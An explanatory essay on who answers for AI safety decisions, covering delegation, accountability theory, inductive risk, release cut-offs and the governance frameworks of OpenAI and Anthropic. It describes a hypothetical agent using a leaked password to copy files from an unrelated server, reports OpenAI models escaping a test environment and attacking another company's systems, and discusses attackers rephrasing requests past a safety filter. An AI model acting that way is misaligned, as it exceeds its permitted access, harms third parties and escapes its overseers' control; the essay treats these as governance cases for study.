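# Who answers for technical safety decisions at AI developers and regulators

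## What is delegated when technical staff judge an AI system safe?

AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build general-purpose models that write software, answer scientific questions and, when run as agents, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The most capable are called frontier models. The same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or prepare a biological weapon, and an agent can also do damage without being told to. So before a developer trains such a model further, uses it internally or sells access to it, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough.

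There is no settled method for judging an AI system safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models, and that there is no stable scientific consensus on these newer models yet. Developers have written safety frameworks, which are published policies on the severe risks they test for, the safeguards they require and who decides. These policies leave a great deal open. Chief executives and ministers rarely have the time or training to settle the open points themselves, so they delegate the authority to do so to engineers, evaluators and technical officials. That authority includes discretion, which is the freedom to choose among options that the rules leave open.

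Governments have their own technical bodies. CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026) is a centre within the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work with more staff and money, but it also lacks direct regulatory powers, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer in July 2026. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under a statute, the AI Act.

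### From training run to release

Tern, a hypothetical model from a hypothetical company, is a coding agent with broad knowledge of science. Its main training run ends in March, and the company hopes to release it in June.

The safety team starts by choosing what to test for. The company's framework names biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the team has to turn these into specific scenarios, such as a novice who wants to grow a pathogen or a criminal group that already runs ransomware. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on the prompt and the tools around them, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. If the Tern team leaves out a scenario, the model is not scored on it, and nobody later in the process has a reason to ask about it.

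Next the team has to decide how hard to work at drawing out the model's abilities, since its first answers can understate them. Testers can rewrite the prompt, give the model tools or train it further on the task, and they stop when they think they have seen enough or when time runs out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' policies against a list of criteria, gave one framework 50% on this point. The framework listed the right techniques but offered no evidence that the testers' efforts would match those of a real attacker. The Tern team spends two weeks on this work, while a determined attacker might spend six months.

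When the results arrive, they are hard to interpret. In the biology trial, 20 novices plan a laboratory procedure with Tern's help and 20 others use only a search engine. Nine succeed with Tern and five without it. The gap is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 9 to plus 49 points, so the data are consistent with Tern giving no help or a great deal of help. A scientist could truthfully write either "no statistically significant uplift" (uplift is the extra success that people have with the model) or "novices succeeded nearly twice as often". The team also has no agreed procedure to follow. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

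The framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model gives "significant" help to an attacker. Whether Tern's help counts as significant depends largely on the comparison, because Tern adds little to what last year's models could do but a lot to what a person can do without AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most frameworks compare a new model with the existing state of the art, which can make a slow rise in danger look normal. It also finds that developers often fail to specify whether they mean a novice or an expert attacker. Two competent evaluators could therefore apply the same framework to the same scores and disagree about whether Tern has crossed the threshold.

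In April another team reports something odd. During a coding test, a Tern agent found a password that an engineer had left in a shared folder and used it to copy files from a server that had nothing to do with the task. Nothing broke. The team can log this as a bug, a near-miss or an incident. Three US agencies offered definitions in October 2026, in voluntary guidance that National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. A control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies or controls, whether explicit or implicit. A near-miss falls short of that but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. (The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, because an executive order told them to use that term in place of AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.)

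Someone still has to decide whether one stray password is significant. Someone also has to find out why the agent used it, because the guidance treats an action as instructed if an attacker planted the instruction. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes incident reporting as formally notifying a designated authority about a qualifying event, so the Tern team sends no notice if it labels the event a "bug".

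By May the company has built a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and hired attackers get only one request in a hundred past it. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who could rephrase the request and try a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Whether the filter is enough depends on how soon the company would notice such an attacker and close the account, which the team can only estimate. Someone has to accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards.

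Finally, someone condenses two hundred pages of results into a two-page summary for the executives, and chooses between "no statistically significant uplift" and "nearly twice as often". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that people need to understand a decision before anyone can hold them accountable for it. They warn that safety documents may no longer prove this understanding, because teams work under time pressure and AI tools can generate coherent text even when no one understands the subject. They propose a written statement in which the decision maker shows they can explain the safety case, reason from it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They have designed tests for such a statement, which no one has taken yet.

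In June the chief executive and two colleagues meet for forty minutes and approve the release. Formally, the go/no-go decision is theirs, but other people framed the question, and another month of testing or a different comparison could have led to a different one. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe a release as "the last of potentially hundreds of decisions" and want companies to record the earlier ones too, including which evaluations staff ran and which incidents they classed as minor. Executives can always ask for more work before they approve a release, but to do that they need some idea of what is missing.

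### Answering for a judgement

Suppose that three months after the release, a criminal group uses Tern to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. Somebody will have to account for the June decision. The word "account" has a fairly exact meaning in the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

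Bovens divides the relation into three stages: information, debate and consequences. Suppose the company's board calls in its head of safety. She hands over the test reports and explains why her team thought Tern fell below the threshold for cyberattacks (information). The directors ask why the testers stopped after two weeks, and who decided that the password was only a bug (debate). They can then dismiss her, order changes to the testing or conclude that she did her job well (consequences). Bovens still counts the relation as accountability in that last case, because the board could have imposed a sanction. *Living Accountability* (Romzek 2015) adds that accountability involves rewards as much as punishments, although the public hears less about them.

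Without possible consequences, only answerability remains, which is the duty to explain. UK AISI might find a hole in Tern's filter and question the company's engineers about it, but it could not order them to fix it. However, Bovens counts informal consequences such as bad publicity. He also points to ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but whose findings lead parliaments to pressure ministers. By that standard, UK AISI's questions could amount to accountability if somebody with power over the company regularly acted on the answers.

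Publishing information achieves less than this. The company behind Tern may publish a system card, a public report on a model's tests, but no particular forum can then make the company answer questions. For this reason, Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, not a form of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue similarly that an internal record of who approved what provides answerability, which becomes accountability only if the explanation can lead to a correction, remedy or sanction.

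Liability is a legal duty to pay, undergo punishment, or make good a harm or breach. The hospital might sue the company and win even if the board finds no employee at fault. The head of safety might also lose her job over a judgement that broke no law. Dubnick (2003), in *Accountability and ethics*, likewise lists answerability and liability as separate forms of accountability, alongside blameworthiness and attributability.

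All this happens after the event. A board that vetoes a release in advance is exercising control, which Bovens treats as a wider idea. But people who expect questions later tend to behave differently beforehand. A tester who knows the board may ask about those two weeks has a reason to write down why they were enough, or to ask for a third week.

### The chain of delegation

Economists and political scientists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent (a different use of the word from "AI agent"). The principal–agent problem arises because the agent usually knows more about the work than the principal and may want something different. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a low score looks the same to an executive whether the model lacks the ability or the testers gave up early. If the testers' bonuses depend on a June release, they have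 a reason to give up early. The executive could find out by repeating the tests, but an executive who repeated every test would gain nothing by delegating.

Bovens writes that in a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to officials. Each is accountable to whoever delegated to them, so everyone in the middle is both an agent and a principal. A similar chain leads to Tern. The public elects a government, the government leaves most decisions about AI models to developers, and the company's executives run the business and pass the safety questions to engineers.

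The link between government and developer differs from the others. A minister gives an official powers that the official would otherwise lack, but a company doesn't need a ministry to give it the power to build Tern. The government "delegates" the decision mostly by not making it. The executives also answer to the company's shareholders, who may care a good deal about the June date. An engineer's explanation can get no further than the chief executive, because the chief executive doesn't owe the public the kind of regular account that a minister owes parliament.

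Government testers could in principle give ministers an independent view of what the engineers know. In the United States, though, nobody in the federal government or at the developers was legally required to listen to the Commerce Department's centre, CAISI, when Transformer examined it. Its staff may also answer to more than one office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, in addition to their formal role in the Commerce Department.

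### Four kinds of accountability

An engineer or official usually answers to several forums at once, each with different expectations. *Accountability in the Public Sector* (Romzek and Dubnick, 1987), a study of NASA and the loss of the shuttle Challenger, sorts accountability arrangements into four types. According to Imperial's university lecture notes, *Accountability*, the types differ in whether control comes from inside or outside the organisation and in how tight it is.

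| Type | Source of control | Degree of control | Example from Tern's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | Inside | High | An evaluator follows the company's test checklist, and a manager reviews the work. |
| Legal | Outside | High | The EU AI Office asks for technical documentation that the AI Act requires the company to keep. |
| Professional | Inside | Low | The biologist who designed the novice trial defends its size to fellow specialists at the company. |
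| Political | Outside | Low | A minister faces questions in parliament about letting hospitals use Tern. |

The same work can satisfy one forum and fail another. An evaluator who completes every item on the checklist has met the manager's demand, even if a specialist would say that 20 people per group were too few to settle the question. Romzek and Dubnick argue that something similar happened at NASA, where trying to meet political and bureaucratic demands drew the agency away from the professional standards that had been its strength.

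Professional accountability depends on managers who defer to experts, and on experts who hold one another to a standard. Bovens's example is medicine, where a disciplinary tribunal examines whether a doctor's work met the profession's standards. People who evaluate AI models have no equivalent tribunal and no licence that could be revoked. Colleagues may criticise the biologist's trial, but the company decides whether that criticism affects Tern's release.

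## Can technical judgement be separated from political choice?

Executives and ministers who delegate safety questions usually expect specialists to establish the facts and the people in charge to decide what to do about them. In government, this idea is called the politics–administration distinction, under which elected leaders choose the ends and officials use their expertise to carry them out. If something like it holds for AI, the testers at the company behind Tern answer only for the quality of their tests. Otherwise, they are also making choices on behalf of people who never gave them that authority.

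### From Wilson to Simon

In the nineteenth century, American parties gave government posts to their supporters. Woodrow Wilson, a young academic who later became US president, wanted to protect the civil service from this. In *The Study of Administration* (1887) he wrote that "administrative questions are not political questions", and that politics should set the tasks of administration without manipulating its offices.

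Wilson thought an administrator should choose the means of doing his work rather than be a mere instrument, just as a household trusts its cook to manage the ovens. In his view, the public should criticise broad policy and stay out of the daily details. He also believed that wide discretion made officials easier to hold responsible, because when many people share a power nobody can tell whom to blame. He admitted that the boundary between administration and the rest of government was very hard to trace.

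In *Politics and Administration* (1900), Frank Goodnow described politics as expressing the state's will and administration as carrying it out. He conceded that no government had ever given each function entirely to a separate body. Executive bodies usually fill in the details of the state's will, within the legislature's general principles. Similarly, in Tern's case, the executives expressed only part of what they wanted when they wrote that "significant" help to an attacker calls for stronger safeguards. The evaluator has to fill in the rest by deciding whether nine successes out of 20 is significant.

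Later scholars thought such gaps ruined the distinction. *The politics-administration dichotomy* (Overeem, 2010) traces the attack to Luther Gulick, who argued in 1933 that any government employee with discretion has to determine policy. Paul Appleby added in 1949 that "policy" is a relative term. Officials use it for decisions made at their own level or above, and call those they can leave to a lower level "administration". The decision to spend two weeks drawing out Tern's abilities would look like administration to the chief executive and policy to the tester who has to work within it.

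Dwight Waldo's *The Administrative State* (1948) became the best-known attack on the distinction between politics and administration. Waldo took the distinction to mean that politicians decide and officials execute, and rejected it both as a description of government and as advice. Critics of the advice worried mainly that officials who only obey may carry out monstrous orders, and that policies may be worse if the people who know most about a subject have no part in making them.

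In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon argued that every decision rests on factual premises, which people can test against the world, and value premises, which they cannot. That a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests is a factual premise, while the judgement that letting one through is acceptable depends on a value premise. Simon wanted elected bodies to supply the values as far as possible and officials to supply the facts, although he knew that most real decisions mix the two. His version of the distinction between technical judgement and political choice can hold even though officials make policy, because it divides the contents of a decision rather than the people who take part in it.

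### Friedrich against Finer

If experts hold some political power regardless of the doctrine, someone has to hold them responsible. Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in 1940 that parliaments could no longer do this alone, because legislators did not understand much of what modern governments did and officials were making policy while carrying it out. He also relied on fellow specialists, who could tell when an official had ignored their field's knowledge, and on a good official's responsiveness to public sentiment. He worried about timidity as well as abuse, and thought officials should be as responsible for inaction as for wrong action.

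Herman Finer (1941), in *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government*, replied that a sense of duty is not the same as being responsible to somebody. Officials who decide for themselves what their profession or the public requires have nobody to correct them when they are wrong, and Finer expected that sooner or later they would abuse their power. He wanted elected representatives to direct officials in as much detail as technically feasible, and to be able to punish them. He denied that this would make government less efficient in the long run. He also accused Friedrich of caricaturing Goodnow, who had said only that each organ of government was "mainly busied" with one function.

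Friedrich's best answer is that elected bodies can correct only the mistakes they notice. Legislators who summoned Tern's head of safety might never think to ask about the two weeks of testing, whereas another evaluator would spot the problem immediately. Finer could reply that the other evaluator has no power to act on it. Specialists may also overlook the same problems as each other, or be lenient with colleagues whose help they will need next year.

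Friedrich and Finer both relied on institutions that are weak in AI. Friedrich needed a profession with settled standards, but people who evaluate models have no agreed procedure even for measuring uplift. Finer needed an elected body that gives directions, but governments leave most decisions about AI models to the developers. Professional review and political control also serve different purposes. Other specialists are better placed than elected officials to find an error in the Tern trial, but their expertise gives them no special right to decide how much danger the public should accept.

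### The distinction as a rule

Patrick Overeem, a Dutch political theorist, has spent years defending the distinction between politics and administration. He argues that Wilson and Goodnow wanted to keep administration out of party politics, while critics from Gulick and Appleby onward attacked a different idea, that it should be kept out of policy. *The Value of the Dichotomy* (Overeem 2005) therefore calls it a non sequitur to reject the distinction on the grounds that officials help to make policy. An official can help make policy, for example by drafting a tax rule, without favouring a party.

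Overeem also points out that the distinction is mainly a norm, and that people breaking a norm does not refute it, just as speeding drivers do not show that speed limits are a mistake. He accepts that a norm with no connection to reality would be useless, but cites evidence that this one still has some. In one study, two researchers analysed 54 stories that public managers told about dealing with elected officials. They concluded that the distinction described the managers' work badly but still guided their behaviour.

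In *Public administration and politics* (2021), Overeem argues that officials should be both separate from politicians and subordinate to them. Officials who are only separate end up ruling, while politicians can use officials who are only subordinate for party ends. Officials can still have discretion under this arrangement because somebody else sets its limits. *Beyond Heterodoxy* (2008) finds that Waldo himself, in his later writings, was ambivalent about the distinction and sometimes favoured it. He tried to imagine a state that had abolished the line between politics and administration, and thought it would be either a utopia or a totalitarian state.

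James Svara would replace the distinction with what he calls complementarity. In his account, elected officials and administrators depend on each other, have overlapping roles and influence each other's work, although the elected officials remain supreme. Overeem finds this too optimistic, because Svara describes people who respect one another's competence and says little about what happens when one side has more power and wants something different. The objection would apply to Tern's testers, whose employer wants to release the model in June.

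Overeem limits his argument to government, and it does not fully apply to a company. Nobody elected Tern's chief executive, and party politics is not the main thing that might distort the tests. But the two requirements still make sense at Tern. The testers need protection from people who want a particular result, and they need someone with legitimate authority to set the limits of their discretion.

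### How appointees and civil servants share decisions

*The Accountable Bureaucrat* (Bernstein and Rodríguez, 2023) offers some evidence of how such an arrangement works in practice, based on 39 long interviews with political appointees and career civil servants from 11 US federal agencies. Civil servants usually researched the options and appointees chose among them. One appointee said that appointees "don't know peanuts compared to the career staff". The staff therefore had a great deal of influence over decisions that formally belonged to the appointees, much as Tern's testers do when they write the two-page summary.

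The White House conveyed priorities and left appointees to work out what these meant. It seldom gave the interviewees specific instructions. Officials who wrote rules under the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, had to balance protection for individual patients against the price of premiums. One of them said that if the president had wanted the lowest possible premiums, or protection at any price, the rules would have reflected that. The official added that the president would never have been involved in a question such as whether to set up a particular system of risk adjustment. A leader can evidently influence a trade-off without understanding the technical methods used to carry it out.

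Agency lawyers similarly told appointees how likely a policy was to fail in court, and avoided saying whether they could adopt it. The appointees then decided whether to take the risk, and sometimes took the blame too. One appointee told her nervous colleagues that if the inspector general blamed anybody, it would be her.

Another interviewee said that career colleagues sometimes called a change "not possible" for operational reasons, and that this often meant they had never done it that way and did not want to. An appointee who knows less than the staff may find it hard to tell a technical obstacle from a preference.

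These interviews are limited evidence because most of the interviewees served under Obama and they were describing their own conduct. Bernstein and Rodríguez inferred accountability from what people told them about their work, rather than asking about it. They also give less weight to sanctions than Bovens does, and more to the duty to justify a position to people who could override it. The interviews do show that experts and decision makers can divide a decision in a workable way when they deal with each other constantly, but Tern's executives had only forty minutes.

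### How much evidence is enough?

A safety threshold is a hard test for Simon's version of the distinction, because whether Tern gives attackers significant help looks like a purely factual question.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner explained why even a factual question can require a value judgement. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner pointed out that people reasonably demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

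Tern's biology trial shows how ordinary statistics can mix technical judgement with political choice. The phrase "no statistically significant uplift" relies on a convention that limits false alarms to about one in 20 when a model gives no help, but sets no limit on missed dangers. If Tern raised the success rate from 25% to 45%, a trial with 20 people in each group would miss the effect about three times in four. The team would need about 90 people in each group to detect it four times in five. A scientist who follows the convention with a small trial is in effect treating a false alarm as worse than a missed danger, perhaps without having thought about it.

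Richard Jeffrey gave the main reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. He also pointed out that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof would suit them all. Tern's testers could report a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, and the executives could use that figure to decide both whether to give Tern to five vetted laboratories and whether to sell it to everyone. The agency lawyers who reported the odds of losing in court were roughly following this advice.

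Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being fairly confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence, and this seems right.

A harder problem arises before anyone calculates a probability, when people classify the evidence. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses studies of the toxic chemical dioxin in which pathologists disagreed about whether the same slides of rat liver showed cancer. They had to classify the borderline slides, and each way of doing so made one kind of error more likely. The graders of Tern's biology trial have the same problem. Suppose that two of the nine successful plans are borderline. If the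 graders pass them, the gap between the groups is 20 percentage points, and if they fail them, it is 10. They could report both figures, and probably should, but a full evaluation contains hundreds of such judgements, and the executives will read only two pages. Jeffrey's approach can leave the largest value judgement to the decision maker, but the testers will still make many small ones.

Some questions are factual in form, but science cannot answer them, even with a well-funded trial. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called them "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). One of his examples was whether a very low dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. An experiment could settle this in principle, but it would need about eight billion mice. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, since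 nobody can build a thousand reactors and watch them for ten thousand years.

Whether Tern helps novices plan a laboratory procedure is an ordinary scientific question, which a trial with 90 people in each group could largely answer. The chance that one of several million users will start an epidemic with Tern's help is trans-scientific. Even a much simpler claim needs extensive testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure, and those attempts have to resemble whatever attackers will try next year. Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where the science stops. Past that point, an expert's estimate may be the best available, but it is partly a judgement, and one honest expert could put Tern's risk at 0.5% and another at 5%.

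### A cut-off for releasing Tern

Suppose, though, that everybody agrees on the probability. Let *p* be the chance that Tern is dangerous, *H* the harm of releasing it if it is dangerous, and *D* the cost of delaying it if it is safe. The expected loss from a release is *p* × *H*. The expected loss from a delay is (1 − *p*) × *D*, because the delay is wasted only if Tern was safe all along. Delay is the better choice when

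*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of *H* to *D*. If the testers put *p* at 2%, the decision comes out like this:

| How many times worse the harm is than the delay (*H*/*D*) | Cut-off | Decision when *p* is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Release |
| 20 | 4.8% | Release |
| 49 | 2.0% | Either |
| 100 | 1.0% | Delay |
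| 500 | 0.2% | Delay |

An executive who thinks the harm would be 100 times as bad as the delay should delay, while a colleague who thinks it would be 20 times as bad should release. They have read the same report, and neither has misjudged the evidence. More testing would end their disagreement only if it moved *p* below 1% or above 4.8%.

If the experts' estimates run from 0.5% to 5%, anyone with a ratio below 19 should release Tern whichever expert is right, and anyone with a ratio above 199 should delay. Resolving the experts' disagreement could change the decision only for people whose ratio is between 19 and 199.

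The ratio depends partly on facts. Specialists can estimate how many hospitals a cyberattack might shut down, or how many software bugs would go unfixed during a month's delay. But they have no technical method for deciding how many unfixed bugs are as bad as one closed hospital, or whether harm to people in other countries should count as much as harm at home. Those are value judgements, and in this example they decide the outcome.

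The formula is simplified in that it assumes a delay always prevents the harm and ignores what the company might learn while it waits. The chance to learn more can be a reason to delay even when *p* is slightly below the cut-off. Some people would also refuse to average over catastrophes, and would set a fixed limit on the probability of one, however much would be lost by delaying. They would still need to decide on that limit, because it can't be derived from the test results.

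### Who should set the ratio?

Much of the Tern decision remains technical. Experts can be right or wrong about how often the filter fails, how wide the confidence interval is, whether the testers used the methods that real attackers use, and how much another month of tests would narrow the estimate. Other experts can check their work. An executive who presses the testers to report 1% instead of 2% because June is approaching is interfering in experts' work, as Wilson wanted to stop politicians from doing.

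The distinction therefore still holds as a rule for both sides. Executives and ministers should leave *p* to the people who can estimate it, and those people should not settle the ratio on their own. This is close to what Overeem wants for government, with separation protecting the estimate and subordination governing the trade-off. Testers can still make small value judgements under this rule, as long as they follow a larger one that somebody else has made openly.

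For that to work, the ratio has to be specific enough to use. If the executives say that missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a grader with a borderline plan has a reason to count it as a success, and the biologist has an argument for recruiting more than 20 people per group. If they say only "significant", the testers have to supply a ratio themselves, perhaps without noticing. The executives should also choose the ratio before they see the results, because once they know that *p* is 2%, they also know that any ratio below 49 will let them release in June.

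In government, elected leaders and the people they appoint have the best claim to set the ratio, and some legal rules are meant to keep the choice with them. A company's executives have a weaker claim, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Suppose that for society as a whole the harm from a dangerous Tern would be 100 times the cost of delay, but that the company would bear a tenth of the harm and all of the cost. Its own ratio would be 10, and even if everyone there were honest and careful, it would release a model that society would be better off delaying. A company can also be too slow to release a model, for instance if hospitals urgently need Tern to repair their software but the company would earn little from helping them.

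*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) argues for democratic control over value-laden choices about AI. It objects that experts and interest groups now settle these choices among themselves, in places such as standards bodies, and that most other people lack the qualifications to take part. Its proposals include citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate. Bogiatzis-Gibbons does not want the public to direct every technical decision, and warns that experts can capture an assembly unless its members hear from competing experts.

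An assembly could discuss whether a closed hospital is closer to 20 or to 100 times as bad as a month without a useful tool, even though it could not check two hundred pages of test results. Its answer might well change with the wording of the question, and one number could not cover both cyberattacks and epidemics. Members would also need specialists to explain what each ratio would mean in practice, which would give the specialists some influence again. Even so, Tern's testers could apply a rough public answer, and the board could check their work against it.

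## Who has the final say inside AI developers?

At most large developers, executives have the final say on whether a model is safe enough. Technical staff test the model and advise the executives, and at a few companies the board can overrule the executives. Developers set these rules in their own safety frameworks and can change them.

### From test scores to the chief executive at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains most of the company's decision rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU, and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how the company decides on releases. When OpenAI published the newer document, it called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

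The process starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that would suggest the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at the "Critical" level creates a new one with no ready precedent. Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee appointed by OpenAI's leadership.

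The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for better evidence, such as a laboratory study by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend a release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stricter conditions.

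The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. They can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

If the company behind Tern had adopted the same rules, and "no statistically significant uplift" left Tern below the chosen score, the advisory group could close the biology question without anyone mentioning that testing lasted two weeks. A careful member would have grounds to object, because OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people might achieve with it, but the objection would depend on someone in the group thinking of it.

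Members of the group serve one-year terms. The leadership decides whether to reappoint them and picks the chair, who has the final say within the group. Advisers can still be frank, as many ministers' advisers are, but they have little protection if they oppose a release or give other unwelcome advice.

The board committee has more distance from management. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. But the rules let the board reverse decisions without requiring it to approve them first, so a release goes ahead unless the directors hear about a problem in time and step in.

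The 2026 document would help directors question a decision later. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it has to write down its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. If a criminal group then used the model to shut down a hospital, the directors could check whether anyone had considered that possibility.

### Stopping a training run

The 2025 rules deal mainly with releases. They also cover some powerful agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and they require safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. Events in 2026 made decisions about training more urgent. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI concluded that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

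Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

OpenAI also gave some of its staff a role in stopping work. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the company expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI therefore has at least one rule that requires people to stop when they are unsure, even though its chief executive can release a model despite the advisory group's doubts. The difference may exist because interrupting one training job usually costs much less than postponing a launch.

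In September OpenAI proposed something similar for whole training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run, and says the company is working on a framework for it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before it could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

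The November post adds that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 framework is firmer, since it makes the group responsible for reviewing every release the framework covers. The post's wording may be looser only because the post also deals with training and internal use. But if the group does not review every determination, somebody has to choose which ones it reviews.

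It's also unclear how long the 2025 rules will last. In them, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first model to meet the threshold.

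### What happened to the Preparedness team?

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, but OpenAI denied this.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that neither side disputes how OpenAI now organises the work. Senior researchers separately lead work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, and all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) adds that Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team, now works on self-improving AI. The two sides disagree mainly about whether several subject leads with the same boss still count as a team.

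The arrangement has some advantages. A specialist in biology probably understands biological risks better than a generalist does, and a board that wants to question the biology tests knows whom to call. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. If Tern were fairly good at both hacking and planning laboratory work, each subject lead might find its abilities in their own subject acceptable without considering an attacker who breaks into a laboratory supplier's ordering system. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could still notice the combination, but only if they looked for it.

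Staff changes also make it harder to question old decisions. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists three recent departures: the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam and the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar. If a board asks in December why someone accepted a risk in June, the person who knows may have left. Rules can also become outdated. The May 2026 framework includes a "Head of Preparedness" among the officers who may propose changes to it, but by August the person who had led that team was doing a different job.

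### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They shared that decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors. Anthropic mentions no change to who decides in its published summaries of later versions.

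The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and release decisions and oversees how the company carries out the policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that the policy does not make clear whether the officer is supposed to make decisions or challenge them. Doing both well would be hard, because an officer who has just approved a release has a reason to defend it.

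Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models together (Anthropic, 2026). The rewrite also removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not meet its safety standards. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate.

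Version 3.2, also from April, gave the Trust new powers to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also requires the company to brief the Trust regularly. Executives can no longer pick a friendly reviewer on their own. These powers do not in themselves let the Trust block a release, though a bad review would put the executives in a difficult position. The Trust could also try to stop a launch through its influence over the board, but choosing new directors would be slow.

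### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers describe their decision rules in less detail, at least in the versions that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three internal councils with a role in governance. Version 3.0 replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can no longer tell which body to ask about a decision.

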